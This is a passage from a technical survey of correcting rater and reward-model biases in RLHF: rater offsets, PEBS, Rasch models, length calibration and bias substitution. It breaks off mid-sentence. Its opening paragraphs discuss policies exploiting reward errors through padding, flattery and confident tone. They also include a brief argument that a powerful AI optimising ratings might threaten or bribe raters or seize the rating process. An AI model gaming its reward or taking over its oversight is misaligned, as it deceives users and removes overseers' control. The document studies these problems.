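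The other participant objects with an example. At 20 he decided to read as many pages as he could each day, and soon shifted to lighter, faster books. Page count was an imperfect measure of what he cared about. He would not call the shift a failure to generalise, because nothing about light books was new or extreme.

The two views can be reconciled. Pages per day was always a poor measure for light books, but it did little harm while he was choosing books for other reasons. In the inequality, $\epsilon$ was always large, so the metric was never accurate everywhere. But the objection is right that optimisation can do damage without producing unusual text, since padding, flattery and an assertive tone are all common in ordinary text.

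The same fact limits what a KL penalty can do. If a behaviour has probability $q$ under the starting policy, adopting it in every response adds $\log(1/q)$ to the KL divergence. That is 13.8 for something the starting model does once in a million responses, and 1.6 for agreeing with a user's mistake, which it might do 20% of the time. The penalty therefore discourages rare behaviour much more than it discourages flattery. It may also discourage threats or bribes to raters, but only to the extent that the starting model rarely produces them, and text from the web contains plenty of both.

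The dialogue's participants disagree most about how large the errors become. The first holds that in many situations ratings are extremely far from what people want, and that a powerful system optimising them would take control of the rating process. The second replies that training would penalise such behaviour, and that a very large and varied set of examples might specify every aspect of the goal that matters. No current experiment settles this, because nobody has yet been able to test the systems and situations involved.

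For present systems, an obvious response is to keep collecting ratings of the policy's own outputs and retrain the reward model on them. This corrects errors that raters can see, such as the triple question marks. But as the dialogue's second participant points out, training then penalises the misleading answers that raters catch and reinforces those they miss. New ratings from the same people contain the same shared bias, so the policy keeps gaining from whatever $c(x)$ rewards.

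## Tests of methods that correct differences between raters

Collecting more ratings from the same people repeats their individual habits along with their shared bias. The individual habits are much easier to correct, and researchers in video testing, peer review and educational measurement have worked on them for decades. Their methods range from subtracting one number per rater to learning what each rater values. All of these methods must distinguish a severe rater from a fair one who happened to get poor responses.

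### Subtracting each rater's average

The simplest correction, centring, subtracts each rater's average score from all their ratings. In the first section's table, the three raters average 85, 60 and 72.5 over the two responses. After centring and adding back the overall average of 72.5, their scores for the padded response B run from 72.5 to 77.5 instead of from 60 to 90. The raters nearly agree, but the response averages are still 70 for A and 75 for B, so the worse response still ranks first. When every rater scores every response, centring cannot change the gaps between response averages.

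Centring does change the differences between responses' scores when raters score different responses. In the earlier example, lenient raters score 2 points higher than severe ones, everyone adds half a point to long responses, and all responses are equally good. Suppose lenient raters give three of the four ratings on each long response and one of the four on each short one. A lenient rater then averages 4.375 and a severe one 2.125. After centring, long responses average 0.375 points higher than short ones, less than the half point that every rater adds. Lenient raters have high averages partly because most of the responses they scored were long, and centring subtracts that part along with their leniency.

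Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, describe a better procedure from P.913, an international standard for testing video quality. The analyst averages the ratings of each video, then calculates each viewer's offset as the mean difference between their scores and those averages. This accounts for some viewers having watched better videos than others. One pass leaves some error because the video averages themselves contain the viewers' offsets. In the example, one pass cuts the apparent effect of length from 1.5 points to 0.75, a second cuts it to 0.56, and further passes bring it closer to 0.5.

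| Method | Balanced assignment | Three-quarters design | Complete separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Centring | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| One pass of P.913 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Offsets and quality fitted jointly | 0.5 | 0.5 | No unique answer |

The entries are the apparent effect of length, and 0.5 is the credit that all the raters share. Under complete separation, centring removes the whole difference between long and short responses, which would be a serious mistake if one kind really were better. Repeating the P.913 steps doesn't help in that case, because the procedure starts at 2.5 and stays there. It also gives no sign that other answers fit equally well.

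Another common correction, z-scoring, also divides by the standard deviation of the rater's scores, to undo stretching or compression of the scale. *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (Li and Bampis, 2016) shows that this works only partially, because the standard deviation includes the rater's noise. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and neither of two raters stretches or compresses the scale, but the careful one adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the careless one adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. A response one point better than average gets an expected z-score of 0.89 from the careful rater and 0.45 from the careless one.

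Centring can also do harm when each rater scores only a few items. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". For example, suppose the standard deviations are 2 points for paper quality, 1 point for the noise in each score, and half a point for reviewers' offsets. A raw score then has an error variance of 1.25. Centring the scores of a reviewer with four papers raises it to 1.75, because the reviewer's average depends more on which papers they received than on their leniency. Centring reduces the error variance only when each reviewer has more than 12 papers.

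### Estimating offsets and quality together

Joint least squares treats each rating as the response's quality plus the rater's offset, and finds the values of both that fit best. It works even when responses are assigned unevenly to raters, as long as overlapping ratings connect all the raters. Li and Bampis consider a typical video test in which 30 viewers rate 200 videos, giving 6,000 ratings for 230 unknowns. The system still needs one more equation, because adding a point to every video's quality and subtracting a point from every viewer's offset leaves all the predictions unchanged.

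Li and Bampis supply the missing equation by setting the first video's quality to its average rating. Li and colleagues instead require the offsets to sum to zero, reasoning that bias is relative and that calling every rater lenient is the same as calling none of them lenient. Neither choice changes how the videos rank, because it only shifts all their quality estimates by the same amount.

Both papers also estimate how consistent each viewer is. In the simpler model, from 2020, the estimated quality of a response is

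$$\hat r(x)=\frac{\sum_j v_j^{-2}\,\big(y_j(x)-\hat b_j\big)}{\sum_j v_j^{-2}}$$

where $\hat b_j$ is the rater's estimated offset and $v_j$ is the standard deviation of the rater's remaining errors. A viewer whose scores scatter twice as widely counts a quarter as much. The fit alternates between updating the qualities, the offsets and the scatter until they settle. This amounts to the P.913 procedure with repetition and weights.

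Li and Bampis tested their version on ratings collected by Netflix, in which a software fault had scrambled the scores of four viewers. The fit estimated very large scatter for those four and so gave their scores almost no weight. When the researchers scrambled more viewers' scores on purpose, the joint fit lost much less accuracy than averaging did, with or without the standard rule for rejecting outlying viewers. The joint fit had no advantage when they replaced individual scores at random across all viewers, because no viewer was then less reliable than the rest.

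These tests mostly measure stability rather than accuracy. Nobody knew the true quality of the videos, so Li and Bampis compared each method's estimates from damaged or partial data with its estimates from the full data. An error that every viewer makes appears in both sets of estimates, so it cancels out of the comparison.

Weighting raters by consistency can strengthen a majority's bias, because the method measures consistency by scatter around the consensus. Suppose 70% of a large pool of raters adds 1 point to long responses and 30% doesn't, half the responses are long, and everyone's ratings have random noise of half a point. An unweighted joint fit adds 0.70 points to long responses. The accurate minority is further from the consensus, so weighting by consistency gives it less weight and raises the added points to about 0.78.

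Researchers who predict the quality of synthetic speech have built neural networks that account for differences between raters. *LDNet* (2021) describes an earlier system, MBNet, in which a "mean net" $f(x)$ predicts the average score of a speech sample. A "bias net" $g(x,j)$ uses the sample and the listener's identity to predict how far that listener will depart from the average. Training minimises a weighted sum of two squared errors, one between $f(x)$ and the average rating, the other between $f(x)+g(x,j)$ and the individual rating. Users can then score new samples with the mean net alone.

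The bias net takes the sample as input, so it can represent a listener who dislikes one particular voice, which a constant offset cannot. This flexibility also means that, without the first loss, any part of $f(x)$ could move into $g(x,j)$ for every listener with no change in the predictions. The first loss prevents this by pulling the mean net toward the average rating, which includes any bias that the listeners share.

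*LDNet* calls the design inefficient because the bias net must be large enough to process speech, even when users later discard it. *Generalization Ability of MOS Prediction Networks* (2021) says that such models tend not to generalise well to other listening tests. One plausible reason is that the average listener differs from test to test.

### Partial pooling and PEBS

With few ratings per person, a separate offset and slope for each rater will partly fit noise, while a shared offset and slope ignores real differences between raters. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. Raj applies it to reward models in PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), which leaves the reward model unchanged.

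PEBS starts from the reward model's score $\hat r(x)$ and fits a line for each rater by least squares:

$$y_j(x)=a_j\,\hat r(x)+b_j+\varepsilon$$

It then moves each rater's slope towards the average slope $\bar a$:

$$\tilde a_j=\omega_j\,\hat a_j+(1-\omega_j)\,\bar a,\qquad \omega_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of true slopes across raters, and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this rater's own estimate. The same formula applies to the offsets, with their own variances. If the true slopes differ a lot across raters, or this rater has supplied many ratings, the weight $\omega_j$ is close to 1 and the estimate stays near the rater's own data.

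Raj tested the method on the PRISM ratings described earlier, using only the 1,394 people who gave at least six ratings. The estimated variance of the offsets was 115.7, which is a standard deviation of about 11 points on the 100-point scale. The remaining noise had a standard deviation of 23.5. For someone with six ratings, $V_j$ for the offset is $23.5^2/6$, or about 92, so the weight is 0.56. If that person seems to score 20 points above the average rater, PEBS estimates the offset as about 11 points. For the most active participant, who gave 144 ratings, the weight is 0.97.

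| Fit | Typical error on held-out ratings | Change from pooled fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's scores without calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for all raters (pooled) | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting a separate line for each person. Shrinkage matters more when data are scarce. In tests with fewer ratings, separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 ratings per person to match the pooled line, whereas PEBS did better than the pooled line with five or more. With around three ratings per person, PEBS did worse, and Raj advises using the pooled line for fewer than five.

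The gain falls to 5.88% when the test holds out whole conversations, which is a stricter check of whether a rater's habits carry over to new topics. P-GenRM, a rival method that groups users into learned types, did better on that test, at 8.13%, but it needs extra computation for each prediction. Raj reports that shrinkage made results worse for 28.1% of raters. Shrinkage pulls estimates most strongly towards the average for people with few ratings, so he recommends checking whether those people come mainly from minority groups.

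No two people rated the same reply in PRISM, but PEBS can still compare raters by comparing each person's ratings with the reward model's predictions. This works if the reward model's errors average out over each person's conversations, but they may not, because participants chose their own topics. If someone asks only about tax law, and the replies are worse than the reward model predicts, PEBS will wrongly estimate that the person is a severe rater.

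Correcting offsets alone gave a gain of 7.46%, and correcting slopes alone gave 0.74%. The gain from offsets appears even when Raj permutes the reward scores so that they contain no information about the replies. This means PEBS mostly learns that raters who have given high ratings will keep giving them, which helps predict the next rating but not which of two replies is better.

The reward model ranked the rater's preferred reply higher in 68.34% of pairs, both with the pooled line and with PEBS. Raj proves that the two shares must be equal, because a line with a positive slope preserves the order of a rater's replies. (One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope after shrinkage, but this did not affect the result.) For the same reason, PEBS cannot change which reply wins in best-of-$N$ selection for a given rater.

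Calibration could still help where the size of a reward gap matters. The average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, although the loss on the median pair hardly changed. Raj attributes this gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets, but offsets cancel when one person judges both replies, so the gain must come from the slopes.

In a reinforcement learning test, a policy trained on the uncorrected reward collapsed once its KL divergence reached 1, while one trained with PEBS did not. This is Raj's most practically interesting result and the hardest to explain, because if the same linear correction applied to every prompt, it would only have rescaled the reward, which produces the same optimal policies at different penalty strengths.

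Raj also relabelled comparisons using the corrected rewards, then trained new models on the new labels. For Mistral 7B, this raised accuracy on unseen raters by 12.9 percentage points. But if the relabelling applied one rater's offset and slope to both replies in a pair, the new labels follow the reward model's ranking. The gain would then come from replacing noisy human choices with that ranking, not from correcting offsets or slopes.

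PEBS made predictions worse in one set of tests on HelpSteer2. This dataset doesn't identify raters, so Raj treated its five attributes, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. When Raj trained reward models to predict coherence, PEBS raised the error for coherence by 171% on Llama-3-8B and by 110% on Yi-1.5-34B, which has a similar architecture. Both reward models gave nearly the same score to every response, which left little variation for PEBS's linear correction to scale. When Raj trained the same base models on verbosity instead, PEBS reduced the error for coherence by about 43%.

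These failures are a reason for caution about weak reward models more than about human raters or Llama models. PEBS improved results on human ratings from PRISM and PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, with all three reward models tested, including one built on Llama-3.2-3B.

### Ordinal models and the summarisation study

Offsets and slopes treat ratings as measurements on an even scale, so that going from 6 to 7 means as much as going from 3 to 4. Ordinal models drop that assumption. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It describes the odds that a rater gives score $k$ rather than the score just below:

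$$\log\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\rho_j-\tau_{jk}$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of output $n$, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of doing well on criterion $i$, and $\rho_j$ is the severity of rater $j$. The threshold $\tau_{jk}$ sets how hard it is to get score $k$ rather than $k-1$ from that rater. Raising a rater's severity by 1 multiplies the odds of the higher score by $e^{-1}$, about 0.37, at every step of the scale. The thresholds can also represent a rater who rarely gives a 1 or a 7.

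The data are 6,312 ratings from OpenAI's summarisation work. Fifteen raters scored summaries of 639 news articles on four criteria, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including trained models, human writers and the first three sentences of each article. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low values to skewed scores, since most raters gave many 7s.

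By average rating, the best model was T5, a supervised model, followed by another supervised model and then by a model trained with human feedback. In the Rasch estimates, which adjust for how lenient or severe each rater is, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages misrepresent the models, because lenient raters raised some models' averages and severe raters lowered others'. A developer who relied on the raw averages might therefore choose the wrong model.

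That conclusion depends on whether the estimates for different models are on the same scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate Rasch model to each source, and each fit needs its own zero point. They caution against comparing the sizes of estimates across the raw, adjusted and unadjusted analyses, but they compare the sources' ranks within each analysis.

Fitting rater offsets separately for each model can fail to remove rater bias, as a small example shows. Models P and Q each deserve a 4. Rater A adds a point, rater B is accurate, and rater C subtracts a point. A and B score P, which averages 4.5, while B and C score Q, which averages 3.5. If the offsets in each separate fit must sum to zero, the estimated qualities are still 4.5 for P and 3.5 for Q, and B appears severe in the first fit and lenient in the second. A joint fit with one offset for B puts A a point above B and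 C a point below, and gives P and Q the same quality. Setting the average quality to zero in each separate fit would be no better, because every model would then tie, even if their true qualities differed.

Scales from separate fits are therefore comparable only if something else gives them the same zero point, such as fixing each rater's severity at the same value in every fit. The study describes no such constraint, and its severity estimates for the same rater vary from source to source. They might vary because raters treat sources differently, because some estimates rest on few ratings, or because the zero points differ between fits.

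Another reason for doubt is that most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they took on. A severe rater would then have lowered all 19 sources by similar amounts, so differences in leniency would have had less effect on the ranking. The ranking also shifted somewhat under a model with no rater terms, in which one of the human-feedback models rose from third to second. Some of the reordering therefore comes from the change of scale rather than from correcting raters.

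Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried adding a term for the source of each summary but could not estimate it. The term was probably redundant, since every summary comes from one source and already has its own quality $\theta_n$. A model without the term, fitted to all 19 sources together with one set of rater parameters, should avoid the problem, and one can then average $\theta_n$ by source. The raters overlap enough to make this plausible. Until someone fits this model, the new ranking is weak evidence that raters' severity hid the quality of the human-feedback models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish present their study only as a proof of concept.

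### Raters with arbitrary scales

All these corrections assume that raters differ in a particular way. Wang and Shah study what is possible without that assumption. In their model, rater $j$ reports $f_j(x)$ for an item of true value $x$, where $f_j$ can be any strictly increasing function. For example, two items that one rater scores 2 and 3 might get 1 and 9 from another.

In the hardest case, two raters each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each rater ranks only one item, so the rankings can't show which item is better. Wang and Shah prove that for any fixed rule based on the scores, there is some pair of scales for which the rule does no better than a coin toss. For example, suppose true values lie between 0 and 1, and one rater reports the true value while the other adds 1. The lenient rater's item always gets the higher score, so choosing the item with the higher score is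 right only half the time.

A randomised rule does better. It chooses the item with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1+w(|y_1-y_2|)}{2}$$

where $w$ is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to but not including 1, such as $w(t)=t/(1+t)$. Suppose the true values are 0.8 and 0.3. If the lenient rater gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, and the rule is right 80% of the time. If the lenient rater gets the worse item, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3, and it is right 33% of the time. The average is 57%. The rule gains because the lenient rater's bonus widens the gap when the higher score is right and narrows it when the higher score is wrong.

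With more raters, applying the same method to random pairs of scores and then taking a majority vote still beats guessing in every case, while the mean and the median of the scores don't, however many raters there are. Averages do become reliable as raters accumulate if offsets are ordinary and assignment is random, but the guarantee also has to cover extreme raters. For example, one of Wang and Shah's simulations includes a person who adds as many points as there are raters, so whichever item this person scores has the higher average.

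Protection against arbitrary scales also reduces accuracy when raters are well calibrated. In a simulation with two raters and the function above, the randomised rule made about 25% fewer errors than guessing when both raters reported true values, and about 9% fewer when one of them added a point. Always choosing the higher score makes no errors in the first case and is no better than guessing in the second. For reward models, the result matters mostly in principle. It shows that scores contain some information beyond rankings even when nobody knows how raters use the scale.

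Like Ji and colleagues' condition on average ratings, this model assumes that raters don't reward length. If every rater scores a padded response above a better short one, the higher-scored response is the worse one under either assignment, and the randomised rule does worse than a coin toss.

### Reward models with rater features

Raters also differ in what they value, and no offset or slope can represent that. Barreto and colleagues give each rater a set of weights on features that the model learns:

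$$r_j(x)=\sum_{k} w_{jk}\,\phi_k(x)$$

The features $\phi_k$ are the same for everyone, and the weight $w_{jk}$ is how much rater $j$ likes feature $k$. The developer fits both to comparisons labelled with rater identities. For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only the weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression. Raters need not judge the same responses, because the shared features link their judgments. However, the training raters' comparisons must together reflect the tastes that later users will have.

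For their main experiments, Barreto and colleagues defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and simulated raters who each liked or disliked each property. The model wasn't given these properties and had to learn its own features. Using ten comparisons from each of 500 new simulated users, it correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. Fitting new weights on top of an ordinary reward model didn't improve it, so the features have to come from training that distinguishes between raters.

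Another test used public reward models as the raters, eight on one dataset and ten on another, and included only examples on which at least three of them disagreed with the majority. The method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. These raters reflect the pooled preferences of groups of people. The result suggests that the method can work on less artificial preferences, but the test didn't include individual people, whose choices would be noisier.

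### Where the shared bias goes

All the models with rater terms split a rating into a part that belongs to the response and a part that belongs to the rater:

$$y_j(x)=q(x)+d_j(x)+\varepsilon$$

Rater $j$'s offset $d_j$ is a constant in the simplest models and depends on the response $x$ in the most flexible ones. In the flexible models, subtracting any function $s(x)$ from the quality estimate $q(x)$ and adding it to every $d_j(x)$ leaves each predicted rating unchanged. If $s(x)$ is the shared bias, the original quality estimate contains it and the new one does not. Both versions fit the ratings equally well, so a method needs some other rule for choosing between them.

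The usual rule makes the raters' deviations average to zero, and shrinkage pulls them towards a common average. Either way, $q(x)$ becomes the average rater's judgment, $r(x)+c(x)$ plus a constant. Models that allow only offsets can't attribute the shared error $c(x)$ to the raters, because a constant can't represent an error that varies between responses. In the Rasch model, for example, a summary that impresses all 15 raters for the wrong reason gets a higher $\theta_n$.

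Rater features can expose a bias that only some raters have. If 70% of raters give a point for length and 30% don't, the fitted weights will show two groups, but not which group is right. The bias can't be detected this way if all the raters give the point, because they don't differ.

Better predictions of held-out ratings don't show that a correction has removed a shared bias either, since a model that includes the bias predicts those ratings best. A correction that removed it would therefore appear to fail Raj's main test. Shared bias can't arise in Barreto and colleagues' simulations, because whatever a simulated rater likes is correct by definition.

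Li and colleagues recognise that a whole group of viewers may be too generous or too harsh, and suggest recruiting a more representative group if a test shows this. That works only if the wider population doesn't share the bias. Otherwise, the developer has to measure raters' deviations from a source that lacks the bias, rather than from the average rater.

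## Tests of methods that correct bias shared by all raters

Even unlimited ratings cannot show how much of an average rating is quality and how much is shared bias. When developers assign raters at random, a response's average rating approaches $r(x)+c(x)$ plus a constant. For any function $s(x)$,

$$r(x)+c(x)=\big[r(x)+s(x)\big]+\big[c(x)-s(x)\big]$$

Adding $s(x)$ to quality and subtracting it from the bias therefore leaves every rating unchanged. The padded response B in the first section's table has an average rating of 75. That average fits the table's assumption that B deserves 60 and gets 15 undeserved points. It also fits B deserving 75 and getting no undeserved points, or deserving 90 and losing 15 because raters unfairly mark padding down.

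A method for correcting shared bias needs information from outside the ratings, and the correction can be no better than that information.

### The same problem in observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what people want from what they do. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into actions and contains all the person's biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. One such planner always produces the observed behaviour, whatever the reward. Someone who orders soup every day may like soup, or may hate it and always choose badly, and watching more meals won't show which is true.

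Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and argue that this preference doesn't help. Some absurd explanations are barely longer than a program that just reproduces the behaviour, such as that the person wants nothing and acts from habit, or that they want each action for its own sake. A realistic account, with goals and a list of human biases, would be longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost no length, so the explanation that a person wants health and pursues it fairly well is hardly simpler than the explanation that they want illness and pursue it badly. The argument is not fully formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and they concede that it fails in some contrived languages.

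The simplest explanation of the ratings is that raters share no errors, so that $r(x)$ is the average rating and $c(x)$ is zero. Ordinary reward modeling is already based on this assumption.

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", which cannot come from observation alone. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well rewards can be inferred under modest assumptions. They simulated twelve agents that moved around small grids, collecting rewards and avoiding penalties. Some agents were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, some gave in to nearby temptations, and half of the twelve acted with random noise. A neural network learned how each agent planned, and the researchers worked backwards from the agent's behaviour to its reward. They measured how much true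 reward an optimal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred reward.

| What the method assumes about the agent | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over agents |
|---|---|
| It plans optimally | 67.0% |
| It plans optimally but with random noise | 79.7% |
| It plans the same way in every grid, and the reward is known in some grids | 89.5% |
| It plans the same way in every grid, and its planning is close to optimal | 86.4% |
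| It plans the same way in every grid | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result. With one further assumption, learning the agents' biases did better than assuming the wrong bias. But "some grids" meant 7,000 out of 8,000, far more outside information than a developer would have about human ratings.

Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because the neural network planned only approximately. For an optimal agent, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the method with known rewards recovered 86.9%. That comparison favors the exact planner a little, since it averaged only 71.9% over all twelve agents and did badly on most of those that acted with noise.

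Their first assumption is that an agent plans the same way everywhere. The equivalent assumption for reward models is that raters make the same errors on responses of known quality as on all other responses.

### Subtracting the average reward for a given length

The cheapest outside information is a belief that some feature, such as length, doesn't matter. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a finished reward model on this basis, with no new labels or training. They collect the model's scores for many responses, estimate the average score at each length, and subtract it:

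$$\hat r_{\text{new}}(x)=\hat r(x)-\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x')\,\big|\,\text{length of } x' \text{ close to length of } x\big]$$

The better of two versions calculates the average with locally weighted regression. This fits a line to responses of similar length, giving the most weight to those closest in length and very little to outliers. Correcting 300,000 responses takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

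For example, suppose responses of about 200 words score 1.0 on average and those of about 600 words score 1.8. A 200-word response scores 1.5 and a 600-word one scores 2.0. The correction subtracts the average for each length, which leaves 0.5 and 0.2, so the shorter response now ranks higher.

Across 33 reward models, the correction raised accuracy on RewardBench by 2.93 points on average, and by 3.11 when Huang and colleagues first applied a fixed penalty for length. The worst-affected model lost about 1 point. The average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The accuracy gain is only limited evidence that the correction works, because always choosing the shorter response is right 60% of the time on this benchmark. Any method that makes a reward model favour shorter responses should therefore gain some accuracy, and the fixed penalty alone gained a little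 over 2 points.

They also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. The table shows two of their four combinations of language model and reward model. The win rate comes from GPT-4's judgments, adjusted statistically for length.

| Scores used to choose pairs | Llama-3-8B with FsfairX | Gemma-2-9B with GRM |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.8% | 63.2% |
| Fixed length penalty | 50.0% | 66.3% |
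| Local average subtracted | 51.4% | 70.5% |

For the Llama model, a fixed penalty gives most of the gain. The more careful correction adds more for Gemma.

The method assumes that longer responses are, on average, no better than shorter ones. If they are better, it subtracts too much. In the notation of the earlier section on regressions, the effect of length on ratings combines its real value $\theta$, the undeserved credit $\gamma$, and other merits that accompany length. Subtracting the local average removes all three. If longer responses deserve 0.5 of the 0.8-point gap in the example above, the right correction is 0.3, and the long response should still score 0.2 higher.

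Huang and colleagues handle such cases with a multiplier that controls how much of the estimated effect to subtract. On RewardBench the best value was 1.4, a deliberate overcorrection to suit a benchmark that favours short answers. The right multiplier cannot be worked out from the scores alone. Huang and colleagues found 1.4 by checking the benchmark's labels, which are outside information about quality.

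A second weakness comes from pooling different prompts. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested the correction on five reward models with best-of-$N$ selection. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models ended up penalising length, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five ended up rewarding length, and one model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

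For example, suppose two answers to a factual question have 50 and 100 words and both score 1, while two essays written for another prompt have 550 and 600 words and both score 2. Length makes no difference to the score within either prompt. But a straight line fitted to all four points rises by about 0.2 per hundred words, and subtracting it puts the longer essay 0.1 below the shorter one. Only comparisons within a prompt matter for choosing a response, so the correction has introduced a bias against longer responses.

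### Removing a direction from the reward model

A developer can also build examples in which the feature is irrelevant. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model pad correct answers to mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The padding leaves correctness unchanged, so if correctness is the standard, a difference in score between the two versions is bias.

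They then changed the reward model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes just before the final score. Call that list $h$. Subtracting the average $h$ of the concise answers from the average $h$ of the padded ones, and scaling the result to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that stands for padding. The correction removes the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

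With $\alpha=1$, the correction removes that part completely. Reward models usually compute the score as a weighted sum $w\cdot h$. The correction then subtracts $\alpha\,(w\cdot p)(p\cdot h)$, where $p\cdot h$ is the model's internal measure of padding and $w\cdot p$ is the weight the model gave that measure.

Fein and colleagues looked for five biases in five reward models. One of the models was an older one built on DeBERTa, and the other four were at or near the top of public rankings.

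| Bias | What they found | Effect of removing a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favoured padded answers, while several newer ones marked them down | Smaller gaps between padded and concise answers |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with a hedge | Smaller penalty in all five models |
| Position | Preferences shifted by 2–28% with the position of the right option | Less variation in three models |
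| Agreement with the user | Models endorsed a user's wrong answer in 24–63% of cases, on questions they could otherwise get right | Less agreement with users who were right, too |
| Style of a particular language model | Weak correlations with reward, about 0.1 on average | Fein and colleagues expect no simple fix |

The newer models' dislike of padding probably doesn't come from human raters. Fein and colleagues attribute it to developers overcorrecting for the preference for long answers when they curated training data. A correction applied to the finished model can deal with errors from either source.

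The length correction also worked on other material. On RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, it reduced the correlation between score and length in the DeBERTa model from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The study counts this as no meaningful loss, though its test allowed a drop of up to 5 points. On mathematics problems with 64 candidate answers each, the highest-scoring answer was correct 62.1% of the time before the correction and 62.8% after.

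Correcting for agreement with the user can also remove useful information, because agreement partly reflects quality. One reward model agreed with users 99.6% of the time when they were right and 58% of the time when they were wrong. A direction that represents agreement in general covers both cases, and separating them requires knowing whether the user is right.

Stated confidence is also a mixed case. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it could identify the right answer. In one model, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it at 0.35. A reward model that already uses a feature well can lose more when that feature is removed.

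### Pressure that moves to another bias

Correcting one bias can also make another more harmful. Suppose raters give undeserved credit both for length and for sounding confident.

| Response | True quality | Credit for length | Credit for confidence | Score | Score without credit for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful but padded | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Brief but overconfident | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

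The correction removes exactly the undeserved credit for length, but it changes the winner from the careful response to the overconfident one, and quality falls from 3 to 2. This happens because the bias toward length had partly cancelled the bias toward overconfidence.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and they observed it in training. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model. The reward was the score from a leading reward model minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens, with four runs at each penalty level.

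| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have seen shorter answers and no harm. Training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage. It is less clear that the damage happened because the reward model scores confident answers higher. Hedges add words, so a length penalty favours dropping them even if confidence has no effect on the reward model's scores. The penalty was also a fixed amount rather than an estimate of the reward model's actual bias, so it may have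 been too large.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't rule out such failures. They construct four starting policies for which every measurement on the test set is identical, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in it. After training with the same correction, one policy improves cleanly, another improves but with a side effect on another feature, a third has its bias shifted to another feature without improving in quality, and the fourth is overcorrected. The outcomes differ because the trained policy depends on how often the starting policy produces each response, which can't be determined from the test set.

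The theorem shows only that such cases exist, not that they are common. Its practical lesson is to measure quality and other features, such as confidence and flattery, in responses from policies trained with and without the correction. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reports all of these measurements. The 30 works include the direction-removal study, which shares three authors with the survey. When Lamparth and colleagues re-tested that study's method, it still improved results for four of the five reward models.

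### Modelling how raters go wrong

A developer who can't name the feature may still know when people's judgment tends to fail. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a rationality parameter $\kappa$ to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(x\text{ beats }x')=\sigma\big(\kappa\,[\hat r(x)-\hat r(x')]\big)$$

With a high $\kappa$, raters nearly always choose the response with the higher reward, and at zero they toss a coin. Most developers use one value for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model for the probability $D$ that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and set

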